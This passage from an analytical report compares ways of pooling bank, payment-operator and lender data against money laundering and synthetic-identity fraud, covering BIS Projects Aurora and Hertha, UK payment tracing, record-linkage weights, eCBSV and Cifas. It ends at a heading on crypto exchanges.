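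Logistic regression and the isolation forest improved only slightly with wider data, whereas the GNN could use the extra links. A bank that joined a pool but kept analysing accounts one at a time might therefore gain little.

The BIS poster *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that the project detected three times as much money laundering. This figure compares joint machine learning with siloed rules, so it includes the gain from using machine learning instead of rules. Compared with siloed machine learning, joint analysis found at most 60% more launderers, even without privacy protection.

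BIS also spent about the same effort on each method and did not tune the machine learning models for the best performance. A bank's specialists might get better results from any of them. They might also write better rules than BIS did, which would reduce the improvement from machine learning.

### Four ways to protect the data

BIS originally planned to put all the transactions in a central pool under homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data were too large. The team could not make the plan work using open-source software on several machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, even though the simulated population was smaller than that of a medium-sized city.

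Encryption makes data much bigger. With keys of a common size, a single Paillier-encrypted amount takes 512 bytes, compared with four or eight bytes unencrypted. Calculations are also slower. For example, a GNN repeatedly replaces negative numbers with zero, but software cannot easily check whether a homomorphically encrypted number is negative, so it has to approximate this step. BIS expects the overhead to fall as hardware manufacturers invest in the technology. In a report on a workshop with academics, BIS (2025) still listed keeping up with transaction volumes as a requirement for privacy technologies.

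The team therefore used homomorphic encryption only for identifying details, such as account numbers, and protected the payment data with noise. Sharing data through a central server worked as follows:

1. Each institution calculates a set of features for each customer and adds noise to them.
2. It encrypts the customer's identifier and sends it to the server with the noisy features.
3. The server compares encrypted identifiers. If two are close enough, it treats them as the same person or business.
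4. A model scores the combined records.
5. The server returns the results, and each institution decrypts the identifiers of its own customers and investigates them.

The BIS tested this method with one server in each country (the national pool) and with one server for all six countries (the cross-border pool). In a hybrid arrangement, each country had its own pool and the countries trained a model together through federated learning. In the fully federated arrangement, institutions shared only model updates.

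The table shows the best model's results in each case, alongside the results without privacy protection.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false positives than siloed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed rules | up to 25% | – |
| Siloed machine learning | over 50% | about 40% |
| National pool, protected | about 60% | close to the cross-border pool |
| Cross-border pool, protected | about 75% | 80% |
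| Hybrid, protected | about 70% | over 75% |
| Fully federated | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Cross-border GNN, unprotected | about 80% | over 75% |

Protecting the cross-border pool reduced recall from about 80% to 75%. This drop is small, but its size depends on the amount of noise. With more noise (a smaller ε), customers would have more privacy and the model would probably miss more launderers.

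The hybrid arrangement may be the easiest to defend. It detected a share of launderers ten percentage points higher than the national pool did, and no country had to send its payment records abroad.

### Why federated learning misses links between banks

Federated learning improves a bank's model by letting it learn from other banks' cases. This mattered a lot in Aurora because each institution had only about 5,350 people and businesses on average, and so would have few launderers to learn from.

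But model weights contain no list of payments. In the layered version of the 60-account scheme, six banks each hold one intermediate account that takes in money from ten people and sends it straight on. A federated model trained on similar cases might help each bank flag its own intermediate account as suspicious. No bank could learn from the shared weights that the other five had found one too, or that the 60 accounts belonged to one operation.

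In Project Aurora, federated learning found up to about 20 percentage points more of the launderers than siloed machine learning, and the protected cross-border pool found only a few points more than that. Federated learning produced no fewer false positives than siloed machine learning, but the cross-border pool cut them by 80%. This may be because a landlord and a money mule look similar in one bank's data, and payments outside that bank help to tell them apart.

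Recall also understates the value of seeing how launderers are connected. BIS points out that two arrangements can find similar numbers of launderers but differ greatly in how much of the criminal network they reveal. A map that connects six alerts is more useful to an investigator than the same alerts viewed separately.

A large bank with thousands of confirmed cases may benefit less from a shared model, but its own data would still lack the links to other banks' accounts.

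### Encrypted data can still be personal data

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, but encryption does not necessarily make data anonymous. If someone with the key can link a record back to a person, the data may count as pseudonymous and therefore still be personal data. Banks must be able to make this link to act on an alert. BIS calls for legal clarity on how to classify protected data but does not offer its own legal assessment.

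The technologies also have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit:

- Someone who monitors a computer's power use or electromagnetic emissions may be able to work out encrypted data.
- Noise makes a record harder to link to a person, but someone with outside information may still manage it.
- Model updates in federated learning can leak enough to reconstruct some of the training data.

Combining technologies can help with the leaks. Banks could add up their model updates using secret shares, as in the three-bank example, so the server would receive the total but not any one bank's update.

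Encryption limits who can read the pooled records, but even perfect encryption would not meet every objection to pooling. The software still scores every customer, and a false alarm can lead a bank to close an innocent person's account. BIS did not decide whether the results should go to a central team or only to the customer's bank. That choice affects privacy at least as much as the encryption does, because an alert can reveal a customer's name to whoever receives it.

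The EU's Article 75 also limits whose information European banks may exchange, and encrypting everyone's payments may not exempt them from those limits. The Dutch utility shut down even though it used coded identities.

### How far the simulation resembles real banking

In Aurora's data, every institution used the same format and no field was missing, whereas real banks spell names differently, leave fields blank and define payment types in their own ways. These differences would make encrypted identifiers harder to match, because nobody could look at the originals to see what had gone wrong.

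The laundering schemes tested in Aurora all lasted 14 days or less, so the model could use the speed of the money as an additional clue. The collection in the 60-account example lasts eight weeks, and a patient operator could let the money sit for months.

BIS also assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, so that a model trained on past cases would work on new ones. Real criminals could change their methods once banks started using such a model. The supervised models also had accurate labels for the planted crimes, so they would look better than models trained on a bank's incomplete case files.

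Payment networks extend beyond any one bank, so the basic reason for joining the data holds despite these simplifications. But the simplifications could affect the size of every gain in the table, so nobody should expect a real system to find 75% of launderers.

### The second phase and other trials

BIS recommended running real-world pilots of Project Aurora at scale, alongside existing systems. It says the project's second phase is intended to deliver tests that could grow into a pilot. Maclean (2025) reports in *Project Aurora’s Vision for the Future of Financial Crime Prevention* that stakeholders responded positively to the project but acknowledged significant hurdles, including regulatory constraints.

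From 7 July to 18 August 2025, BIS invited banks, technology companies, academics and public agencies to submit examples of PETs in use against financial crime. BIS's *Open call* asked for systems running on real personal data instead of synthetic data. It gave priority to five uses:

- checking a customer's details against another organisation's records without revealing the query;
- mapping networks of accounts across several institutions;
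- counting how often a pattern occurs across institutions without revealing each one's count;
- analysing how different pieces of data relate to each other across institutions;
- federated machine learning.

The form included questions about what each project had achieved and how the organisers had measured it, information that Aurora's simulation could not provide. BIS planned to discuss selected projects at a workshop in Stockholm on 7 and 8 October 2025 and to use the material in a public report.

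In November 2026, more than a year after the workshop date, the project's web page listed no report, case studies or test results from the second phase. The page still described the project as ongoing, but BIS had last updated it on the day the call opened. In the foreword to its annual report, BIS (2026) said it was reviewing its technology projects and consolidating its work. This review might explain the delay, although the foreword did not mention Aurora.

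The US and UK governments worked together on prize challenges to encourage new technology against financial crime, and AMLP Forum notes that privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) could help. It also reports that Swift, which carries banks' payment messages, tried PETs with 13 institutions, using over 10 million test transactions.

Tian's team came closest to a test on real payments, in their work on Alipay and a bank. But they compared scrambled summaries of payments rather than running fully homomorphic encryption across many banks, the approach that proved too computationally demanding for Aurora.

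The company DESILO now hopes to sell that approach in Europe. It says its HOLMES system uses fully homomorphic encryption to combine warning signs from several banks without the central server being able to decrypt any bank's data (DESILO, 2026). It has set up a company in Luxembourg to test the system before Article 75 takes effect in July 2027, but in August 2026 it was still looking for a bank to take part.

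## Payment systems and messaging networks as observers above the banks

Some organisations already hold records of payments between many banks and could search them for criminal networks without building a new pool. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the payment usually passes through a shared system, whose operator keeps a record of both accounts. The operator gets this record from its ordinary work, whereas the Dutch banks had to send copies of their customers' payments to a new company to create one. Searching the operator's record for criminals would still be a new use of the data.

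### What each network can see

An instant-payment system, such as Faster Payments in the UK, moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the bank that issued a customer's card with the shop's bank. Swift carries messages in which banks instruct each other to make payments, many of them international. Swift (2025) says it connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, but it holds no money and manages no accounts.

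| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-payment operator | Transfers between accounts at its member banks, with the amount and time | Cash, card payments, other payment systems |
| Card network | Purchases and withdrawals on its own cards, with the merchant or cash machine | Bank transfers, cash deposits, other card networks |
| Swift | Payment messages that banks send each other over its network | Payments that travel over other networks, such as most domestic instant payments |

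Payment systems and messaging networks don't have the banks' customer files, which contain identity documents, declared income and past alerts. They also miss most transfers between two customers of the same bank, because the bank can make these by changing two balances in its own ledger.

In the 60-account example, this last gap could hide most of the scheme. If the three mules at each institution pay an intermediate account at the same institution, the instant-payment operator has no record of those 60 links and sees only 20 accounts paying one collector. In the layered version, where the six intermediate accounts are at other banks, the operator has all 66 links in one place.

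An operator can also lose track of money once it leaves its system. *Following the Fraud* (Swaine, 2025) summarises research by the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, that used Lloyds data to study two months of payments out of known mule accounts. The money left by Faster Payments, cards and cash, so no single operator could have followed all of it.

### Project Hertha

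In Project Hertha, published in 2025, BIS and the Bank of England tested how much an instant-payment operator could add to what banks detect on their own. They simulated 308 million transactions over a year in 1.8 million personal accounts at eight banks. AI models trained on anonymised bank data generated the payment histories, which the researchers adjusted to match British statistics. They then planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, designed with help from experts. The data contained no business accounts, so the experiment could not show how well an operator would spot shell companies.

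The simulated banks had full data on their own customers, but the operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment in its system, plus codes for the two accounts. Many real operators also hold names and addresses, but BIS left these out because using them properly would require linking them to outside data, which could raise privacy concerns.

The researchers trained their models on the first nine months and tested them on the last three. They withheld all labelled cases of three scheme types to see whether the models could detect schemes they had not learned from. The table shows the share of illicit accounts found by the banks alone, by the operator alone, and by banks that added the operator's risk scores to their own models.

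| Scheme types | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Three new types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator, with far less data, did nearly as well as the banks. Using both worked better than using either alone, so the operator's scores must have flagged some accounts that the banks would have missed. BIS describes the improvement as 12% overall and 26% for new types, but these are relative gains, and the overall gain is only five percentage points.

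The gain also depended on how banks used the operator's scores. Banks that relied on those scores alone did worse than banks that ignored them. Making the operator's score an input to the bank's model worked better than taking the higher of the bank's and the operator's scores. The model could then learn when the operator's score tended to be right.

### Why about half the flags were wrong

Every method in the table flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, and about 1% of accounts were illicit. When these two shares are equal, recall and precision are equal too. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are illicit, and the banks flag 1,000 accounts. If 490 of the flagged accounts are illicit, the banks have found 49% of the illicit accounts (recall), and 49% of their flags are correct (precision).

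The other 510 flagged accounts belong to honest customers. Without the operator's scores, the banks would have found 440 illicit accounts and flagged 560 honest customers. The scores help them find 50 more illicit accounts and investigate 50 fewer honest customers.

A real bank can't match its flagging rate to the share of accounts that are illicit, because it doesn't know that share. If 0.1% of accounts were illicit and the bank flagged 1%, at least nine in ten flags would be wrong, however good the model was.

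### Which schemes became easier to find

The operator's scores helped with some types of scheme and not with others. The table uses average precision, as the graph benchmarks did.

| Type | Payment pattern | Banks alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather-scatter | 6% | 12% |
| 2 | Scatter-gather | 37% | 34% |
| 3 | Stack | 93% | 86% |
| 4 | Fan-out | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | Fan-in, with large cross-border flows | 26% | 38% |
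| 6 | Fan-in, with large cash withdrawals | 17% | 38% |
| 7 | No network pattern | 79% | 90% |
| 8 (new) | Cycle | 4% | 8% |
| 9 (new) | Stack | 20% | 16% |
| 10 (new) | Random | 1% | 1% |

BIS singles out types 1, 4 and 5 as gaining from collaboration. It shows the other changes only as bars in a chart, and some of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

According to BIS, operators help most when a scheme uses many accounts within one payment network, and least when it uses few accounts and a mix of payment methods. The two fan-ins fit this explanation, and they are the types that most resemble dispersed accumulation. But scatter-gathers and stacks also use many accounts, and their scores fell slightly, while type 7 improved despite having no network pattern. One possible reason is that a single model ranked all the types together, so learning to recognise some of them better may have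 pushed others down the list.

Some of the biggest relative gains started from very low scores. The score for gather-scatter doubled, but only to 12%, so a bank looking for those accounts would still raise many false alarms.

On the operator's data, supervised models found 31% of the accounts in the new types of scheme, while models that only looked for anomalies found 5%. Since the flagging rate was again 1%, about 95% of the anomaly models' flags were wrong. Unusual payments, such as a deposit on a house, are mostly innocent.

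The new types of scheme had a lot in common with the old ones, which helps explain why past cases were useful in finding them. Type 9 is a stack, like type 3, and shares three of its warning signs with type 4: new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour and dealings with risky countries. A criminal who invented a less familiar scheme would probably be harder to catch than these figures suggest.

BIS also tried a deep learning model, which finds its own patterns in the raw transactions. It raised the operator's average precision from 0.40 to 0.46 overall, and from 0.10 to 0.23 for new types. But its decisions are harder to explain, which matters to the bank that has to investigate its flags.

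### Why Aurora's gain looks so much larger

Project Aurora found three times as many launderers, while Hertha found 12% more illicit accounts. The gains differ mainly because the projects used different baselines. Aurora compared its results with those of rules applied separately at each institution. In Hertha, the banks used machine learning both with and without the payment system operator's help, so the 12% measures only what the operator added.

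| Comparison | Found before | Found after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora: siloed rules against a protected cross-border pool with machine learning | up to 25% | about 75% | threefold |
| Aurora: siloed machine learning against the same pool | over 50% | about 75% | less than 50% |
| Aurora: siloed machine learning against a protected national pool | over 50% | about 60% | less than about 20% |
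| Hertha: banks' machine learning, without and with the operator's scores | 44% | 49% | 12% |

The third row is the closest match for Hertha, which also covered a single country. The two projects' results are fairly close when both start from machine learning.

The remaining differences in design also favour Aurora. Its institutions averaged about 5,350 customers each, against about 225,000 accounts per bank in Hertha. A larger bank sees more of any scheme by itself and has more cases to learn from, so it gains less from outside help. All of Aurora's schemes were networks of accounts, whereas some of Hertha's were not. Hertha's operator also had no access to card payments or cash, which an ideal pool would include.

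### Tracing stolen money in the UK

Operators have been tracing money between British banks since 2018. Mastercard's *The rise of the mule* (2019) describes a service that its subsidiary Vocalink launched with Pay.UK, the not-for-profit company that runs Faster Payments. The service starts with a confirmed fraud, unlike Hertha's models, which looked for suspicious accounts without a tip-off. Software follows the stolen money from the first account into those that received it next, even if the criminals have split it between several banks. It then alerts each bank to its own suspected mules.

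In a trial with 12 institutions, Vocalink used two years of payments to map nearly 100 million accounts. Most of the mule networks it found were short chains, but one large central network contained about a quarter of all the suspected mule accounts. In one trace that Mastercard shows, stolen money was moved out in a series of payments that started at £985 and fell by £1 each time. Many of the payments were less than a minute apart, and Mastercard thought they were probably an automated attack.

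In one case, a customer's fraud report led to an account four steps along a chain of mules. Most of the money then went to a second account at the same bank, and that account was also passing on large sums. Further investigation uncovered a ring of over 70 active accounts, all since shut down. This is good evidence that tracing the money from a single victim's report can reveal a large network.

It is less clear how often this happens. Mastercard said that within weeks of the launch, banks had investigated thousands of accounts and found hundreds of mules unknown to the authorities, but it described the share of correct alerts only as "a notable percentage". More recently, Mastercard's *Financial crime management* claims its tracing product, TRACE, uncovers over 100 new mule accounts a month. In the Philippines, the interbank network BancNet has adopted TRACE for the InstaPay instant-payment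 system, according to FStech's *Mastercard to tackle financial crime in Asia Pacific with new AI service*.

Tracing depends on a victim noticing the loss, so the operator could not use it to find drug money in the 60 accounts. Finding that money would take something more like Hertha's models.

### Stopping a payment before it leaves

Tracing also helps banks judge payments that have not yet gone through. Finextra's *Mastercard AI tool helps UK banks take on real-time payment scams* describes a product that combines Mastercard's information about mule accounts with details such as the amount and the payer's history. The product gives the victim's bank a risk score in time to stop the payment. Lloyds, NatWest, Monzo and TSB are among the banks using it.

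Pay.UK tested this kind of scoring in a three-month pilot, giving Visa, Featurespace and Synectics historic Faster Payments data from participating banks. Each company built its own models. *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports that the models improved fraud detection by 40% on average, with five false alarms for every fraud they caught, so only about 17% of the flags were correct. Pay.UK estimated that the service would detect over £112 million of fraud a year, though persuading a customer to stop a payment as they make it is harder than detecting a past fraud.

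Visa says that in its part of the pilot it analysed billions of past payments, more than half of the annual UK total, and identified 54% of the frauds that the banks' own systems had missed. FF News' *Visa’s New AI Tool for Faster Payments Could Help Save UK* carried the company's announcement. Both this figure and the 40% come from companies with a service to promote. They do not show that Visa did better than its partners, because the 54% is a share of missed frauds and the 40% is an increase in detection.

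These tools mainly look for payments by victims of fraud, although some also address networks. FStech's *Visa updates A2A Protect to prevent fraud before payments leave accounts* reports that banks can receive warnings about coordinated fraud if they agree to share data with Visa.

### Swift's trials and India's shared model

Swift offers smaller banks an AI-enhanced service that flags suspicious payments in real time. Swift has also used privacy-enhancing technologies to test two ways for banks to pool information. In one trial, banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the other, they used federated learning to train a joint model on artificial transactions. Swift says this model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

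That comparison is fairer than Aurora's because both of Swift's models used machine learning. But Swift's announcement doesn't give the detection rates or the number of false alarms, so the model that was twice as effective might have found only 4% of frauds while the other found 2%. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has taken a different approach by encouraging banks to adopt a common tool. Its innovation arm developed MuleHunter.ai, a machine learning model for finding mule accounts, which the bank's governor announced in December 2024 (RBIH, 2025). In November 2025 his successor said the tool was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month (Free Press Journal, *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month*, 2025). With around 20 banks using it, that would be roughly 1,000 accounts per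 bank each month.

The public cannot check this figure. MediaNama (2025) filed a freedom of information request and learned that 23 banks had adopted the tool by 10 December 2025. The central bank refused to disclose the number of accounts the tool had identified or the number that banks had acted on, saying this could harm competitive interests. It also had no information about formal coordination with law enforcement over the tool. Angel One's *Banks Urged to Adopt MuleHunter AI for Curbing Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that a senior finance official was still urging banks to adopt it quickly in May 2026.

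Each bank has to adopt MuleHunter separately, so it looks more like a shared model than a system that observes activity across banks. Like federated learning, it does not by itself show which accounts at other banks belong to the same ring.

### Who acts on an operator's flag

An operator can flag an account, but it can't question the customer or close the account. Hertha assumed that banks would keep these responsibilities. The operator would send its risk scores to every bank with an affected account. Each bank would compare the scores with its own information, decide whether to investigate, and report any confirmed suspicion to the FIU.

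British banks already work in much the same way. One bank blocked a business account after an alert and grew more suspicious when the owner never called to ask why. The bank then used Vocalink's tracing to see who else had dealt with the accounts that paid into the blocked one, and found 29 active suspect accounts.

BIS leaves open what an operator itself should have to report. If only banks report, an operator could identify a network that the authorities never hear about, because each bank sees nothing unusual in its own few accounts. But if operators also had to report, they would be reporting suspicions about people whose identity documents and income they had never seen.

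Hertha's design also requires banks to tell the operator how each investigation ended, so that it can retrain its models. At first, an operator could train them on banks' past fraud cases and SARs, police intelligence or simulated crimes. Where secrecy rules prevent it from seeing SARs, as in the United States, it might have to use account closures instead. BIS warns that any feedback system must avoid tipping off suspects.

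Feedback from banks could make the models worse at detecting dispersed accumulation. Suppose the operator correctly flags all 60 accounts in a ring. Each of the 20 banks receives three flags, sees three customers with modest incomes and clears them. Together, the banks tell the operator that all 60 flags were wrong, and retraining on that feedback makes its model less likely to flag the next such ring.

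To prevent this, the operator would have to tell each bank why it had flagged the accounts. BIS suggests naming the likely type of scheme and the other banks involved, and letting those banks investigate together, although Hertha tested neither. A bank that knew three of its customers belonged to a suspected group of 60 would look at them much more carefully. But it would also learn of a suspected link to other banks' customers before anyone had confirmed a crime, and if the operator were wrong, 60 innocent people could come under suspicion at once.

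## Detecting synthetic identities across lenders

Payment records connect accounts only through the money that moves between them. Firms collect names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers when customers apply for an account or a loan. Comparing these details across firms can connect accounts with no payments between them, if whoever opened them reused a detail. Lenders do this mainly to find synthetic identities, which are invented people with a mix of real and false details.

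### How an invented person gets a credit file

The Federal Reserve's *How Is a Synthetic Identity Created?* describes three methods: making up every detail, slightly altering a real identity, and mixing real details with false ones. In the United States, the most important detail is the Social Security number, which the government issues to track earnings and benefits but lenders use as a general identity number. According to the Federal Reserve's *Allure of a Synthetic to a Fraudster*, fraudsters often choose numbers that belong to children, elderly people or prisoners, who rarely check their credit.

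At first, the credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing, have no record of the invented person. A lender that checks with a bureau finds no credit history and usually rejects the application. But the inquiry makes the bureau open a file, because US law requires one for a new applicant and the bureau assumes the applicant is real. The file then serves as evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender approves, and can then build a good credit record over months or years. If the real owner of the Social Security number later applies for credit, they may have to prove who they are.

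A synthetic identity looks like an ordinary customer to each lender. The first sees someone with no credit history, like a school leaver or a recent immigrant, and later lenders see someone who pays on time. In a case from the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 2*, an applicant's file showed eight recent credit inquiries, but the bank approved a $20,000 credit line. The customer made every payment for three years, and the bank doubled the limit. The customer then spent the full $40,000 and did not repay it. The bank wrote the money off as a credit loss and did not report fraud.

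Fraudsters can also use invented people to open deposit accounts and move money from other crimes through them. The operator in the earlier example could hold some or all of the 60 accounts this way, without recruiting money mules for them.

### What several lenders can see together

Inventing new details for every identity takes effort, so fraudsters often reuse some. The Federal Reserve's *Link Analysis Overview* recommends looking for one SSN under two names, or one phone number, email address or device shared by several customers. It also suggests searching for near matches, since fraudsters may change a real detail slightly.

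A lender can search its own customers for these signs, but it will miss details that the fraudster reused elsewhere. Suppose the 60 accounts belong to 60 invented people who share 12 phone numbers, five people to a number. If the three customers at each institution have different numbers, no institution sees any sharing. Pooled records would show 12 phone numbers with five names each. If some people in different groups also shared an address, an analyst could link those groups. This would work even if the money never converged, which is the case where pooled payment records fail.

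Pooled data can also reveal a burst of applications to several lenders. This is weaker evidence, because people comparing car loans also apply to several lenders in a short time, and the bank in the Federal Reserve's case lent the money despite eight inquiries.

Socure's *Government fraud patterns report* (2025) found that identity thieves strike again after intervals ranging from less than a day to 21 days, and that they use the same stolen or synthetic identities against businesses and government programmes. Socure sells identity checks and argues for pooled data of the kind it offers, so its findings need independent confirmation. If they are right, a database that members update once a month would miss the fastest attacks.

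### How much a matching detail proves

Record linkage is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person. A shared detail might be a coincidence, and one person's records might differ because of a typing error. The Fellegi-Sunter model, the most common statistical method, gives each field that agrees a weight:

weight = log₂(m/u)

Here m is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. The weight is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the records describe the same person.

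For example, people whose ages span about 30 years have roughly 10,000 possible dates of birth, according to *Fellegi Sunter*, a guide by the UK Ministry of Justice's Analytical Services. Two of them chosen at random therefore share a date of birth about 0.01% of the time, so u is 0.0001. If errors and gaps make the dates disagree in a fifth of true matches, m is 0.8, m/u is 8,000, and the weight is about 13 bits.

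Thirteen bits is not enough to establish a match. If two lenders each hold one record on the same 10 million people, a random record from one lender has a one in 10 million chance of belonging to the same person as a random record from the other, which gives a starting weight of about −23 bits. The table adds three fields in turn, with made-up values for surname and address.

| Field that agrees | m | u | Weight (bits) | Odds of one person so far |
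|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | −23.3 | 1 to 10 million |
| Date of birth | 0.8 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | 1 to 1,250 |
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Address | 0.5 | 0.00001 | +15.6 | 36,000 to 1 |

A field that disagrees has a weight of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative. For date of birth, it is −2.3 bits.

In practice, a match between two records can remain doubtful even after every field has been compared. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) works through a pair of records in which a matching postcode is stronger evidence than a matching surname, because fewer people share a postcode by chance. The genders don't match, which counts against the pair, and the model gives a 94% probability that the records belong to the same person. If a lender accepted 100 such pairs, about six would be wrong.

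These calculations can find one invented person at several lenders. To find several invented people controlled by one operator, an analyst would have to redefine m as the chance that a field agrees when the same operator controls both identities. A shared device would then count for much more than a difference in names.

### Why relatives can look like one person

Suppose two sisters live together and have the same surname but different dates of birth. With the table's values, their surname and address add 25.4 bits and their dates of birth subtract 2.3. The total almost cancels the starting weight, so the model gives nearly even odds that they are one person. Comparing first names would help separate them. Twins would be even harder to separate, since all three fields would agree.

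The mistake comes from assuming that the fields are independent. Strangers seldom share a surname, but people who live together often do. If half the pairs of different people at the same address share a surname, then u for surname should be 0.5 when the addresses match, and the surname match adds less than one bit instead of 9.8. With that correction, the chance that the sisters are one person falls to about 0.2%.

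Shared housing can also make honest applicants look suspicious. A residence with 500 students has hundreds of unrelated applicants at one address, many with short credit histories. Families may put several people's accounts under one phone number. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats a shared phone as more suspicious when the customers are not apparently related. But a lender may not know which customers are related, and could refuse an honest applicant a loan because of a housemate's application.

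### Checking an applicant against government records

A lender can detect some synthetic identities on its own. Since June 2020, the US Social Security Administration has run a service, eCBSV, that checks whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match the agency's records, provided the applicant consents first. A made-up name attached to a child's number should fail the check, but a thief using one real person's complete details would pass.

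GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that lenders used the Social Security Administration's verification service far less than the agency had expected. The agency had projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks for fiscal 2021, but the service handled 76.8 million checks in fiscal 2023, about 7% of the projected number. Most direct users were credit bureaus or other service providers, which submitted checks for about 946 financial institutions.

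Of the 16 firms GAO interviewed, 15 complained about the fees, and 10 said a plain "no" was hard to interpret because it could mean fraud, a typing error or a different version of a name. Social Security Administration officials resisted giving more detail, partly because they feared it would help fraudsters. But the agency now says in its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* that it will identify which details do not match.

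SSA also announced lower fees in March 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Enhancements, cost reductions announced for Social Security verification system* (2025). In April, the annual fee for a firm making seven million checks fell from $4.5 million to about $3.2 million. But SSA based the new fees on only 68 million checks a year, as PolicyRisk's *SSA slashes SSN check fees* reports.

Nobody knows how many invented people the service has stopped. GAO found that SSA had set no goals or measures for the service's use or benefit, and officials said their main aim was to recover its cost. PRAC, the US committee overseeing pandemic relief spending, used the results of similar checks to estimate that about 1.4 million relief applications had potentially stolen or invalid SSNs, leading to over $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, but the estimate does not separate invented people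 from stolen identities.

eCBSV also does little to connect lenders. The Social Security Administration's *eCBSV Archive* bars users from storing the agency's reply. If the same invented person fails the check at ten lenders, none of them learns from eCBSV about the other failures.

### Credit bureaus, credit unions and Cifas

Credit bureaus are better placed to make that connection, because they receive inquiries from many lenders. They also sell identity checks based on details that utilities, lenders and applicants have supplied. But a bureau may have opened its file on an invented person because of the fraudster's application, so a lender that checks the identity against that file could be falsely reassured.

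Some lenders pool data through companies that serve them jointly. The Federal Reserve's *Use Case* describes one such company, a credit union service organisation that built its own software to link customers and transactions. The organisation estimates that the software has prevented millions of dollars in losses, but its two examples of success are blocking card fraud and an attempt to take over accounts, neither of which involves an invented person.

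In the UK, the non-profit Cifas runs the National Fraud Database for nearly 800 members, including banks, insurers, retailers and telecoms companies. Members recorded over 444,000 cases in 2025, more than 242,000 of them identity fraud, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). A phone company that discovers a false applicant can use the database to warn a lender. The first firm an invented person approaches gets less protection than later ones, because a member has to discover the fraud before it can be recorded. Cifas says its members prevented £2.4 billion in losses across all types of fraud in 2025.

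Cifas's figures don't make clear whether synthetic identities are becoming more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that "false identity" filings fell by 35% in the first half of the year, although Cifas saw growing concern about synthetic identities. Criminals may have switched to impersonating real people, since impersonation using the victim's real address rose by 12%. Or they may have become better at inventing identities, so that Cifas members recognised fewer of them.

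The American figures are even less certain. GAO reports that institutions filed about 3,000 SARs on synthetic identities in 2021, covering $182 million. It also cites an outside study that put losses in 2020 at $20 billion, about 110 times as much. Some of the gap exists because banks write off fraud as bad debt, but the Federal Reserve (2020) also blames inconsistent definitions and detection methods. The outside estimate is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether shared data reduce losses.

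Evidence on detection rates is similarly thin. National Mortgage News' *How Fed aims to help lenders spot synthetic identity fraud* quotes a Federal Reserve paper on one credit union's machine learning tool, which flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests. That recall is high, but the quoted result omits how many honest applicants the tool flagged. The result also covers only one lender's tool, so it does not measure what other lenders' data would add.

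### Generated documents and faces

Even before generative AI became widespread, the Federal Reserve considered the documents often used to open accounts easy to fabricate. Cifas now says that AI lets criminals create convincing impersonations, fake documents and synthetic identities quickly and in large numbers. It again warned of AI-enabled impersonation and digitally manipulated documents in August 2026, in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Neither Cifas announcement gives the number of cases that involved AI-generated material.

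Credit Connect's *Identity fraud rises by 9%* reports the credit bureau Experian's claim that synthetic or AI-generated identities make up 42% of cases in its analysis. Experian also says that potentially fraudulent savings account openings rose by 53%, largely because criminals used AI-generated identities to open accounts for stolen or laundered money. That would be directly relevant to detecting funds accumulated across many institutions, but Experian sells fraud checks, and its category combines invented people with AI-generated material.

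A generated passport or face may fool a lender that relies on images, but it does not make a false name match an SSN in the government's records or hide a phone number that the fraudster has used at another lender. Shared data should therefore become more useful as images become less trustworthy. But AI also makes new details easier to produce, so fraudsters may reuse fewer of them and leave fewer links to find.

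### When the account holder is real

None of these identity checks will expose a real person who opens an account honestly and later lends or sells it, because the name, number, face and documents are all genuine. If 60 such people hold the 60 accounts, they will all pass a government check, and record linkage will correctly identify them as 60 different people.

Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to money mules in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, since Cifas had recently introduced a separate category for mules. People under 30 made up 57% of the cases. Many of them probably had short credit histories and shared addresses, which makes a search for synthetic identities more likely to flag them by mistake.

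After mules hand over their accounts, banks that pool device records could still link the accounts if an operator logs in to several of them from one device. But the Federal Reserve says institutions tend not to check identity again once an account is open. And if the mules log in from their own phones and make the payments themselves, the accounts have no device in common.

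## Crypto exchanges and the Travel Rule

The pools described so far depend on someone collecting records that banks, lenders or payment operators keep private. For most crypto assets, a pooled record already exists. A blockchain such as Bitcoin, Ethereum or Tron is a public ledger that lists the amount and time of each transfer between addresses, and anyone can download and search it. However, an address is just a string of characters, and the ledger doesn't record who controls it.

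### What the ledger shows and what exchanges know

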